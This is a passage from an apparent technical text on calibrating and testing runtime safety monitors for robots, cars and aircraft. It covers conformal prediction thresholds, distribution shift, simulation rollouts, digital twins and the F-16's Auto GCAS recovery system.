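A safety claim usually concerns one monitor, so the supplier may want confidence in that monitor's own false-alarm rate. The engineer can gain this confidence by setting the threshold at a higher-ranked score. Using the 98th smallest of 99 scores gives 96% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%, but the monitor will miss more failures because the threshold is higher. If the engineer uses the largest score as the threshold, 95% confidence requires 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, the same calculation as for failure-free trials. This is about three times as many runs as the bound on the average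 rate requires.

### False alarms or misses

The bound applies only to the kind of run that the engineer recorded. Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers would raise false alarms in only 5% of successful runs, yet miss 95% of failures.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a failure detector this way. The detector monitors robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At every step, it computes a failure score between 0 and 1 from the model's internal features. The threshold changes during the run because the scores of successful runs also rise and fall. If a new run succeeds and is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that its score ever crosses the threshold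 is at most *α*.

Park and colleagues averaged their results over *α* values of 15%, 20% and 25%. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. On tasks held out from training, it ranged from 71.3% on one simulated benchmark to 97.2% for a set of kitchen tasks on a real robot arm. At 71.3%, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 57%. If false alarms occurred in 20% of successful runs, the detector missed 37% of failures, and the conformal bound would allow an even higher miss rate.

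To limit misses, the engineer has to calibrate on recorded failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver-warning system. A model forecasts where other road users will go, and the score is the predicted distance to one of them, so a low score means danger. The engineer sorts the predicted distances from recorded situations that turned out to be dangerous and uses the one at rank *k* as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new predicted distance is at or below the threshold. By the same proof, it misses a dangerous situation with probability at most *α*.

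With 19 recorded failures, using the largest of the 19 distances as the threshold guarantees a miss rate of at most 1/20, or 5%. No finite threshold guarantees a lower rate, so a monitor with a 4% limit would have to raise an alarm in every situation. Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious rule, which raises an alarm in every situation even with a 5% limit and 19 failures. They also prove that, with *n* recorded failures and a limit of *α* on the miss rate, no rule based only on the ranking of the scores can have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (*n* + 1)*α*. With nine recorded failures and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alarm.

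They tested the method on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, with roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. A situation counted as dangerous if another road user came within a chosen distance, weighted by direction, so the results concern close approaches rather than collisions. Miss rates stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 s, so a 1% rate would mean 1.8 false alarms an hour. The researchers used only one trajectory from each scene, and a car monitoring every nearby road user could raise more false alarms.

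In a second test, the system had to warn when a robot was about to fail to pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms on 4% of successful grasps. When the researchers replaced the score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore of little use without a measured false-alarm rate.

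The driving results also varied between calibration sets. Luo and colleagues describe the variation in the miss rate over 100 repetitions as very low. At a setting of 6% on the Lyft data, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points.

They argue that a guarantee for one fixed monitor would require on the order of 1/*α*² failures. Their inequality gives about 600 for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. A monitor that catches every recorded failure needs only 59, by the exact calculation above. Even 59 genuine failures can be hard to collect. The data must also show what happens without a warning. Once the monitor is in use, people respond to its alarms and so prevent many of the failures needed to recalibrate it.

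### Changed conditions

A team that records runs in summer and deploys the monitor in winter cannot assume exchangeability. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold for a stated amount of change. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the two conditions in the probability of any event. If this distance is at most *η*, then a threshold that a share *α* − *η* of runs exceed in the old conditions is one that at most a share *α* exceed in the new ones. The corrected rank is

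$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\eta)\rceil$$

With 99 runs and *α* = 5%, a shift of 2% moves the threshold from the 95th score to the 97th, and a shift of 4% moves it to the 99th, the largest. With a shift of 5%, there is no finite threshold, however many runs the engineer records. For example, 5% of the new trips might take place in snow, which the recordings lack, and every one of those trips might trigger a false alarm.

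Zhao and colleagues apply the correction to forecasts. In one example, an F-16 has to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. The monitor predicts how well the flight will meet this requirement, then subtracts a margin that should cover the forecast's error in 80% of flights. The researchers added random noise to the height of one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They estimated the shift at 14.2%, so the corrected margin had to cover about 94% of the recorded errors. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, only the corrected margin achieved the intended 80%. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same score and reports the same outcome.

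This bound covers safe and dangerous flights together. If one flight in a hundred is dangerous, the monitor could wrongly clear every dangerous flight and still be wrong only 1% of the time. Limiting the share of dangerous flights it misses still requires calibration on dangerous flights alone.

Small physical changes can also exceed the error allowance. In a second experiment, in which a simulated robot arm picked up a box, the researchers moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each of two axes. They estimated the resulting shift at 5.1%. Their 20% error allowance still left a usable threshold, but a 5% allowance would not have.

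The engineer also has to know *η*. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the arm from 800 runs in each condition. A team with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those and would not need the correction. Without such runs, the engineer has to choose *η* by judgement, and the researchers suggest treating it as a tuning parameter. A safety claim that uses a robust threshold should therefore include the value of *η* and the reason for choosing it.

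### Dependence between successive readings

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 99 images in about ten seconds, but they all show the same stretch of road in the same light, so they contain little more information than one image. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) point out that successive inputs are correlated in time and therefore not exchangeable, so some standard methods for combining evidence from several readings cannot be used directly. Their alternatives include a sliding window and extra images that an autoencoder generates from the current one. In a simulated emergency-braking system, these techniques detected heavy rain in under a second with very few false alarms. But Cai and Koutsoukos call them heuristic, and the test results support them, not the conformal proof.

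The usual fix is to treat a whole run as one example, so Luo and colleagues drew a single trajectory at random from each driving scene. The bound then holds for any one new situation, even one from a long drive, but errors within the drive may still cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one potential collision. It is more worrying for a company with a large fleet, because one unusual condition could cause many missed alarms at once.

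A bound that covers one moment is also weaker than one that covers the whole run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) separates these two guarantees for a monitor that estimates from camera images how well the system has met a requirement over the last few seconds. Assuming that whole episodes are exchangeable, the paper gives one guarantee that holds at every moment of an episode simultaneously and another that holds at a single moment chosen at random. If an episode has 100 readings and the error rate at a random moment is 5%, the share of episodes containing an error can be as low as 5% when the errors all fall in the same episodes, but it is 99.4% when they occur independently.

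A guarantee for the whole run requires more data, because an hour of driving may count as only one example. It also requires a higher threshold, because the threshold has to allow for the most extreme reading in each run, and the monitor will therefore miss more anomalies. How much higher depends on what the engineer calibrates. Hoxha and colleagues compared two monitors. The first estimates the current situation and reconstructs the recent past from those estimates, while the second directly predicts the result for the whole time window. The first gave tighter bounds for short windows, but for long ones the second gave bounds up to four times tighter.

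### Thresholds that adapt during operation

An adaptive threshold needs neither exchangeability nor an estimate of the shift, because the monitor keeps correcting it. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, describe the standard rule. The monitor replaces *α* with a value *αₖ* that it updates after each reading:

$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\gamma(\alpha-e_k)$$

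Here *eₖ* is 1 if the monitor made an error at step *k* and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. For a monitor that limits false alarms, an error lowers *αₖ* and so raises the threshold. Adding up *T* updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}e_k-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0-\alpha_T}{\gamma T}$$

*αₖ* cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the threshold is infinite and no errors can occur, while above 1 every reading counts as an error. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, and the average error rate approaches *α* for any data.

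The guarantee covers only this long-run average. With *γ* = 0.01, the average over any stretch of *T* readings can differ from *α* by up to about 100/*T*. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point therefore takes about 10,000 readings, or nearly three hours at one per second. The errors may also all fall in the few seconds when an alarm matters.

The rule requires feedback after each reading on whether the monitor was wrong. A forecast of the next position is easy to check because the true position soon becomes known, but when the monitor misses a rare accident, the correction comes only after the accident. If every alarm were instead counted as false, a real fault that kept the scores high would stop the monitor from raising alarms. With *γ* = 0.01 and *α* = 5%, each alarm would lower *αₖ* by 0.0095, so six in a row would take it from 0.05 to below zero, and the alarms would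 stop.

Wu and colleagues criticise the standard rule because it reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They use it to set the safety margin of a controller, and they replace *eₖ* with

$$L_k=e_k\,(1+\beta c_k)$$

where *cₖ* is the severity of the resulting safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and *β* is a chosen weight. With *β* = 10, an error that leads to the worst possible violation lowers *αₖ* by 0.11 instead of 0.0095, so the controller becomes cautious much faster. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard rule in all their experiments. The stronger response still comes after the violation, and their guarantees still concern long-run averages. Someone also has to define the severity scale in advance.

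### Averages that hide a dangerous group

A bound on the overall miss rate can hold exactly and still leave some people or situations poorly protected. Suppose 90% of a car's dangerous events happen by day and 10% at night. If the monitor misses 1% of the daytime events and 41% of those at night, its overall miss rate is 5%. The artificial pancreas monitor had a similar problem when it used thresholds learned from other patients.

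Calibrating each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this problem. The proof then applies within each group, so the night-time threshold limits the miss rate at night. Luo and colleagues use a simple form of this method, calibrating only on dangerous situations. Their bound on the miss rate therefore holds however common danger is, although the share of alarms that are real still depends on how often danger occurs.

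Each group needs its own data, with at least 19 recorded failures for a 5% limit on misses. Splitting by day or night, wet or dry, and town or motorway makes eight groups, which need at least 152 failures in total. With only 19 failures in a group, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points between calibration sets. Luo and colleagues' goals for future work include a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining, which they say would have to use data efficiently to be practical for robots.

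The monitor must also be able to detect which group applies, which is easy for darkness but hard for road grip. No list of groups is complete, so a group with its own threshold can still contain a dangerous subgroup that nobody thought to separate.

### Warning test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp et al., 2025) applies the method to new aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure that behaviour, and the monitor has to warn them 0.25 s before the aircraft becomes unsafe.

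The researchers used a linear flight model from members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Its state consists of the sideslip angle, roll rate and yaw rate, and its controls are the ailerons and rudder. For each run, they drew the model's parameters at random from a known range and simulated a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies the rudder in one direction for a second and then in the other for a second. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They continued until they had 50 unsafe runs, and kept the safe runs as well.

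The monitor works in three stages. A prediction model takes the last three readings, 0.05 s apart, and forecasts the reading 0.25 s ahead. Each reading has six values: the three state variables, the two control positions and the sideways acceleration. The researchers fitted the model, a linear formula, to the safe runs by least squares.

A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares the forecast *y* with forecasts from the recorded runs. For the unsafe runs it uses the forecast made 0.25 s before the failure. The score is

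$$s(y)=\min_{u\in U}\lVert y-u\rVert^2-\min_{v\in V}\lVert y-v\rVert^2$$

where *U* contains the unsafe examples and *V* the safe ones. A low score means that the forecast lies closer to an unsafe example than to a safe one.

In the last stage, conformal prediction sets the threshold. The researchers score each of the 50 unsafe examples against the other 49 and the safe ones, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank ⌈51(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the target miss rate. For a miss rate of 10%, this is the 46th smallest score. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is at or below the threshold. Using the same 50 examples for classification and calibration saves data without weakening the bound on the miss rate. Adding a new unsafe example to the set could only lower the other scores, so leaving it out can raise the threshold and cause extra alarms, but it cannot cause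 extra misses. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate that gives a finite threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The pilot also sees a continuous value between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value. It is roughly the share of recorded unsafe runs that looked no more dangerous than the flight does now. A pilot could easily misread a value of 0.5 as a 50% chance of failure. The value peaked about 0.25 s before the failure in the unsafe example flight and stayed at its minimum in the safe one.

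Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from a new set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alarm stayed below the chosen limit. They also measured how often a safe flight finished without any alarm, and compared four alternatives:

| Alternative | Result compared with the full monitor |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on the raw readings, without a forecast | More false alarms |
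| Nearest neighbours on readings compressed by a standard statistical method | More false alarms |
| Threshold on the current sideways acceleration | More false alarms |
| Threshold on the forecast sideways acceleration | Fewer false alarms |

The simple threshold on the forecast acceleration did best, so most of the benefit came from the forecast, not the classifier. The threshold slightly exceeded its miss limit in the test, which the researchers attribute to averaging over only ten repetitions. They defend the classifier as a general tool for when the aircraft cannot check the safety requirement in flight, for example because the check requires a slow structural calculation, but they had not yet tested such a case.

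The test conditions were favourable because a linear formula is well suited to forecasting a linear aircraft model, and the test flights came from the same range of parameters as the calibration flights. A real aircraft near its performance limits may behave nonlinearly or have parameters outside that range, and then the bound no longer applies. The warning time is also very short for a person, who needs about a quarter of a second to begin to react.

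The miss rate is an average over possible aircraft, so its limit may not hold for the one aircraft a test pilot flies. Because the parameters fully determine the flight in this simulation, a monitor that misses an aircraft once will miss it every time the aircraft repeats the same manoeuvre. With a 10% limit, up to one in ten of the aircraft that become unsafe may never trigger a timely alarm.

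## Simulating ahead while the system runs

In the flight-test monitor, most of the benefit came from forecasting the aircraft's motion 0.25 s ahead. A monitor can go further by simulating many possible futures from the current state and raising an alarm if too many of them end in failure. This approach doesn't require recorded failures, because a simulator can produce collisions that have never happened, but the simulator must be accurate in dangerous situations and fast enough to finish while a car can still brake.

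### From the present state to an alarm

Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the present positions and speeds from the sensors, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
2. Draw a starting state at random from within that uncertainty.
3. Draw random disturbances, such as the grip of the road, and random actions for other people, such as whether and when the pedestrian steps out.
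4. Simulate the motion in small time steps up to a fixed horizon, and record whether the car hits the pedestrian.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *N* rollouts, and raise an alarm if the share that end in a collision exceeds a threshold *λ*.

In symbols, rollout *i* follows the model *f* from one step to the next, and the monitor estimates the risk as an average:

$$x^{(i)}_{k+1}=f\big(x^{(i)}_k,u^{(i)}_k,w^{(i)}_k\big),\qquad \hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}I_i,\qquad \text{alarm if } \hat r>\lambda$$

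Here *x* is the state, *u* the car's commands, *w* the random disturbances and actions of others, and *Iᵢ* is 1 if rollout *i* contains a collision and 0 otherwise.

Counting collisions gives the same score to a rollout in which the car passes 10 cm from the pedestrian and one in which it passes at 5 m. The monitor can instead grade each rollout by the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian or by its speed at impact. These grades can show danger before any rollout contains a collision, but the engineer has to decide how much weight to give a near miss.

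### Simulating the present course or the escape

The engineer also has to decide what the car does in the rollouts. If it carries out its planned commands, the rollouts show whether the plan is dangerous. If it brakes hard from the first step, they show whether braking would still prevent a collision.

The two versions raise alarms at different times. If a stationary queue is 60 m ahead, a car that holds its speed reaches it in 3 s. A monitor that simulates the present course over 3 s raises an alarm, even if the driver is about to brake as usual. A monitor that simulates braking finds that the car stops after 33 m, so it raises no alarm until the queue is much closer. This second monitor produces fewer false alarms, but it acts near the last moment, when a small error in the assumed braking can cause a collision.

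The horizon depends on this choice. Simulated braking has to continue until the car stops, which takes 3.3 s. A rollout that ends after 2 s, with the car moving at 8 m/s, would miss any later collision. If the rollouts follow the present course, the monitor has to detect the collision while the obstacle is at least 33 m away. At 20 m/s, that requires a horizon of 1.7 s plus the delays in sensing, computing and braking. A longer horizon gives more warning, but the forecast is less certain and false alarms are more frequent.

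*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* measures the benefit of looking ahead. Its monitor simulates one future for each proposed command, without random sampling. The researchers tested it on a simulated highway where a faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, drove into restricted areas or used up its fuel budget. They ran 108 tests with each monitor:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run | Computing time per step |
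|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 | – |
| Checks mission rules in the present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Simulates ahead, checks driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 | 0.075 ms |
| Simulates ahead, checks driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 | 0.080 ms |

The monitor that checked only the present state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission, so it did not raise the completion rate. The monitor that looked ahead only for collisions detected no mission faults, because a rollout reveals only violations of the requirements that the software checks. With the full monitor, 27% of missions still failed. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±9 percentage points, but the 108 tests share three random seeds and three road layouts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

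### How many rollouts are enough

The estimated risk varies from one set of rollouts to the next. If the true chance of a collision is *p*, the standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A monitor that uses 300 rollouts has plenty to detect common dangers. Suppose it raises an alarm when more than 5% of the rollouts, or at least 16 of them, contain a collision. If the true chance of a collision is 10%, about 30 rollouts contain one, with a standard deviation of 5, so the monitor almost always raises an alarm.

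A collision with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 would almost never reach that threshold. It still matters, because a driver who ran this risk once a day would have a collision about every three years. The engineer could lower the threshold so that a single colliding rollout triggers an alarm. But the chance that at least one of the 300 rollouts contains the collision is only

$$1-(1-0.001)^{300}\approx 0.26$$

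The monitor therefore misses the danger in 74% of such decisions. It needs about 3,000 rollouts to find the danger 95% of the time, which is consistent with the 3/*n* rule. It could spread these over ten successive decisions, but that takes a second, in which the car travels 20 m.

Raising an alarm whenever a single rollout ends in a collision also causes many false alarms. If the simulated chance of a collision in ordinary driving is 1 in 100,000 per decision, 0.3% of decisions trigger an alarm, or about 108 an hour at ten decisions a second.

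Importance sampling can reduce the number of rollouts needed by choosing the random events more carefully. Suppose the collision happens only if the car in front brakes very hard, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The engineer can make it brake hard in 30 of the 300 rollouts, so the monitor is certain to find the collision. Hard braking is then 100 times too frequent, so each of those 30 collisions counts as a hundredth of a collision. The estimated risk is 0.3/300, or 1 in 1,000, which matches the true risk. The technique works only if the engineer knows in advance which behaviour is dangerous. Engineers also use it offline, where they have far more time to search for rare failures.

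Running more rollouts doesn't help if the simulator leaves out the event. Suppose that nine-tenths of the 1-in-1,000 risk comes from an unsecured load falling off the lorry ahead, and the simulator's lorries never lose their loads. A million rollouts then give an estimate close to 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of only 1 in 100,000, but the estimate is ten times too low. Hodge and colleagues point out that designers may specify the deployment environment incompletely, or may not know it at all, so designers can't be sure the simulator includes every such event.

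### Computing time and model detail

The highway monitor took 0.080 ms per step to simulate a single future. At that rate, 300 rollouts on one processor take 24 ms and 3,000 take 0.24 s. For the car whose sensors first detect an obstacle at 40 m, the total delay can be at most 0.33 s, so 3,000 rollouts would use up most of it. Rollouts are independent, so several processors can share the work.

A more detailed simulator might model the tyres and suspension or generate camera images. If each rollout took 10 ms, 300 of them would take 3 s on one processor, and the car would have travelled 60 m before the result was ready. Even a correct forecast would then count as a miss because it came too late. Engineers therefore often have to use a simpler model, and they can compare it with a detailed one offline to measure its errors.

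Even when the simulation is fast, the state it started from is out of date by the time it finishes. If the computation takes 0.1 s, the car has moved 2 m since the monitor estimated its state. The monitor can correct for this by starting the rollouts from the state it predicts for the end of the computation, but only if the computing time is predictable. A processor that is occasionally busy with other work may deliver the result late in crowded scenes, which have the most objects to simulate.

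### How errors grow with the horizon

A monitor can miss a danger because it samples too few futures or finishes too late. It can also start from the wrong state, simulate the wrong physics or wrongly predict what other people will do, and these three errors grow at different rates.

An error of 1 m in the measured distance to an obstacle is still 1 m at the end of the rollout. If the measured speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the position is wrong by 0.5 m after one second and 1.5 m after three. An error in the deceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. If the simulator assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² but the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 1 m after one second and 9 m after three.

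In some systems, errors feed on themselves. Suppose each step adds a new error *ε* and multiplies the existing error by *g*. After *H* steps, the total is

$$e_H=\varepsilon\,\frac{g^H-1}{g-1}$$

or *εH* if *g* is exactly 1. Take 30 steps of 0.1 s and a new error of 1 cm per step. With *g* = 1, the error after 3 s is 30 cm. With *g* = 1.1, as in a system that amplifies small deviations, it is 1.6 m. With *g* = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm, however long the horizon, because the system damps deviations as fast as the model adds them. A tank that drains by gravity behaves in this way, and its monitor can use a much longer horizon than a car's.

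Wrong assumptions about other people can affect every rollout at once. In the tailgating example, the follower avoids a collision only by reacting within half a second. If every simulated driver reacts within 0.4 s, no rollout contains a collision, but a real driver who takes 1 s would still crash. Assuming instead that nobody reacts causes many false alarms during ordinary merging. Traffic recordings can help engineers choose realistic reaction times, but they include few drivers in the seconds before a crash.

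An engineer can measure the total error by replaying recorded trips, forecasting from many points in each, and comparing each forecast with what happened one, two and three seconds later. Conformal prediction can turn these errors into a safety margin for each horizon, but recordings from dry roads give no information about the 9 m error on a wet road.

### Digital twins and learned models

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular car, plant or aircraft that uses sensor data from the real system to stay in step with it. A general simulator of a car model, by contrast, assumes typical brakes, tyres and loads. The water tank's Kalman filter is a very simple digital twin. A fuller twin also adjusts its parameters. For example, if the car slows less than expected each time the driver brakes, the twin can lower its assumed braking strength before an emergency occurs.

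The same adjustment can hide a fault. If the tank's level sensor starts to read 100 mm too low, the filter's estimate soon becomes 100 mm too low as well, as happened with the earlier offset. If the inflow raises the level by 2 mm/s, every later forecast then predicts the overflow 50 s too late. A twin that also adjusts its parameters might fit a slow sensor drift by adding a small leak to its model. A digital twin used as a monitor therefore needs a measurement that it does not use to correct itself, such as the float switch near the rim.

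When engineers cannot write down a system's equations, they can train a simulator on recordings of the system. This learned world model predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the chosen action. Neural networks can even predict future camera images. But a network trained mostly on successful runs has few examples of how a failure develops, so its rollouts may drift back towards ordinary outcomes. Each prediction is also the input for the next, so errors can grow as the formula for *e_H* describes.

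*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler kind of learned model and allows for errors in it. In its example, a landing aircraft must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the ground. The model represents the situation as one of a finite number of states, which the monitor cannot observe directly because its sensors are noisy. The method uses simulated runs to learn a range for the probability of moving from each state to the next. The monitor then calculates the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps, using the values within those ranges that give the highest risk.

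For example, suppose the data show that a truck waiting beside the runway enters it with a probability of between 0.5% and 2% in any second. Over ten seconds, the risk is between

$$1-0.995^{10}\approx 4.9\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.98^{10}\approx 18.3\%$$

With an alarm threshold of 10%, the monitor raises an alarm because it uses the higher value, even though the lower one would not trigger it. More data narrow the range and so reduce unnecessary alarms. The learning procedure uses tests to find where the monitor's decisions are still uncertain and concentrates on improving the model there.

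This calculation includes every path through the model, so it cannot miss a 1-in-1,000 path by chance, as 300 rollouts can. Skurka and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensors. The ideal monitor can still be wrong, because noisy readings may make a dangerous situation look safe. Skurka and colleagues also report that, with the same amount of data, their monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the readings.

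The proof assumes that the engineer knows every state and every possible move between states, for instance from the laws of motion. If the model has no move from the grass to the runway, the calculated risk from a truck driving across the grass is zero. Dividing continuous motion into a manageable number of states also loses detail, which is a serious limitation when a difference of a few metres determines whether two vehicles collide.

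### The F-16's automatic recovery

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a monitor that simulates an escape maneuver, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out in a tight turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths to ground collisions.

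Skoog (2009), who managed the design's development at NASA, explains it in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. In this projection, the aircraft first continues its present motion while the system reacts. It then rolls wings level and pulls up at 5 g, as computed by a model of the autopilot, and finally climbs straight. The projection accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

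Auto GCAS compares this path with a stored terrain map and needs no new sensors. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* explains that the system finds its position on the map by satellite navigation. The software scans an area around the expected path, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band, which produces a single terrain profile that is quick to check. The profile is never lower than the mapped terrain in the scanned area, but a peak off to one side can count as if it were straight ahead. The software also allows for uncertainty in the path and the terrain.

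The system starts the recovery at the last moment at which the projected path still clears the terrain. A rough calculation shows how much room that takes. At 250 m/s in a 30° dive, a 5 g pull-up leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards after subtracting gravity. The radius of the curve is then

$$R=\frac{250^2}{4\times 9.81}\approx 1{,}590\text{ m}$$

and the aircraft loses *R*(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m before it is level. If reacting and rolling take 1 s, it loses another 125 m. The recovery must therefore start at least 340 m above the ground, and a further delay of half a second would cost 63 m.

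Acting so late keeps the system from interrupting pilots who fly low on purpose. Skoog ranks doing no harm first among the design criteria, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The aircraft therefore manoeuvres only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. With this ranking, the system may miss some impending collisions but gives fewer false alarms. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a string of earlier safety systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Her team concluded that a successful system had to produce no nuisance alarms and recover the aircraft by itself.

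A fighter can usually avoid terrain by climbing, but a large aircraft climbs less steeply and may have to turn away instead. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) explored systems for heavy aircraft that consider several escape paths. Such a monitor can wait until the last usable path is about to be lost, which avoids alarms when a straight climb would fail but a turn would work.

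### The evidence for Auto GCAS

During the test flights, engineers measured safety margins in seconds instead of metres. The margin was how much later a recovery could have started and still succeeded. Measuring it in seconds accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance. The team simulated every run before flying it, and reduced the margin from at least 4 s to 3, 2 and then 1.5 s. They went no lower for safety reasons, so evidence about recoveries with smaller margins has to come from simulation or real emergencies.

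Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights with no failures. If these were independent trials, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure probability below 0.18%. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a crew, the weather and often the terrain. Counting each flight as one trial gives a bound of 2.9%. Both bounds apply to the planned test conditions, not to every emergency.

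By May 2016, Air Combat Command had counted four saves. AFRL later put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports 11 F-16s saved, based on information from the Air Force Safety Center, and adds three incidents with F-22s. The Safety Center regards all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one definite. Experts can disagree about what counts as a save because they have to judge what would have happened without the system.

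These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, and few monitors in the research literature have such evidence. We cannot calculate a miss rate from the saves alone, because we would also need the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. An AFRL expert says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carry it. The Air Force added it to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

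This success is harder to repeat with cars, which have to allow for the many things a pedestrian might do. For the F-16, a single projected path with safety margins is enough because the terrain is mapped and does not move, engineers know the aircraft's flight characteristics well, and one escape manoeuvre works in most situations.

### What Auto GCAS does not cover

Collisions between aircraft account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and Auto GCAS does not prevent them. Another aircraft can turn at any moment, so a forecast needs up-to-date information about its movements. AFRL developed Auto ICAS, a combined system for avoiding ground and midair collisions, and tested it successfully in flight in 2017. The aircraft would exchange positions and speeds by radio, but AFRL reported that no data link with the necessary speed and encryption was available for operational use.

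The projected profile also omits any mast or crane that is missing from the stored map. A model that assumes normal thrust and working flight controls gives the wrong recovery path for an aircraft that has lost either.

The analogue flight controls on older F-16s cannot run the recovery software. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's upgraded F-16s still lacked the system in January 2026 for this reason, and that the defence minister hoped to equip them all by the end of 2027.

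Auto GCAS can also fail at the same time as the instruments the pilot relies on. On 6 May 2023, an F-16C in South Korea lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, while it was in cloud. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the flight instruments then showed a false horizon without a failure warning. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Auto GCAS among the systems affected by the power loss, and the pilot could not start an automatic recovery manually either. A former F-16 instructor quoted by NOWnews warns that Auto GCAS also cannot act if the mission computer, which supplies its data, fails.

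## Testing the monitor in simulation before deployment

The Auto GCAS team never flew a test recovery with a margin below 1.5 s, because it was too dangerous. Most teams have the same problem with the events their monitors are meant to catch, so they simulate those events. They may want to find dangerous events that the monitor misses, or to estimate how often it misses them. These tasks need different methods, because a search that is good at finding failures reveals little about how often they happen.

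### Testing the controller and monitor together

The controller influences which dangerous situations arise, so a monitor that works with one controller may miss the failures of another. Engineers therefore simulate the controller, the monitor and the environment together and look for dangerous events that occur without a timely alarm.

When an alarm triggers a fallback, such as braking a car, and no crash follows, the alarm may have prevented a crash or may have been false. To find out, an engineer can simulate each case twice with the same random events, ignoring alarms in the first run and obeying them in the second. If the car crashes in the first run without a timely alarm, the monitor missed the danger. If the car finishes that run safely despite an alarm, the alarm was false. If the car crashes only when it obeys the alarm, the monitor caused the crash. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based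 Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar comparison of the system with and without its monitor, using the misses and false alarms it reveals to improve the monitor.

### Falsification

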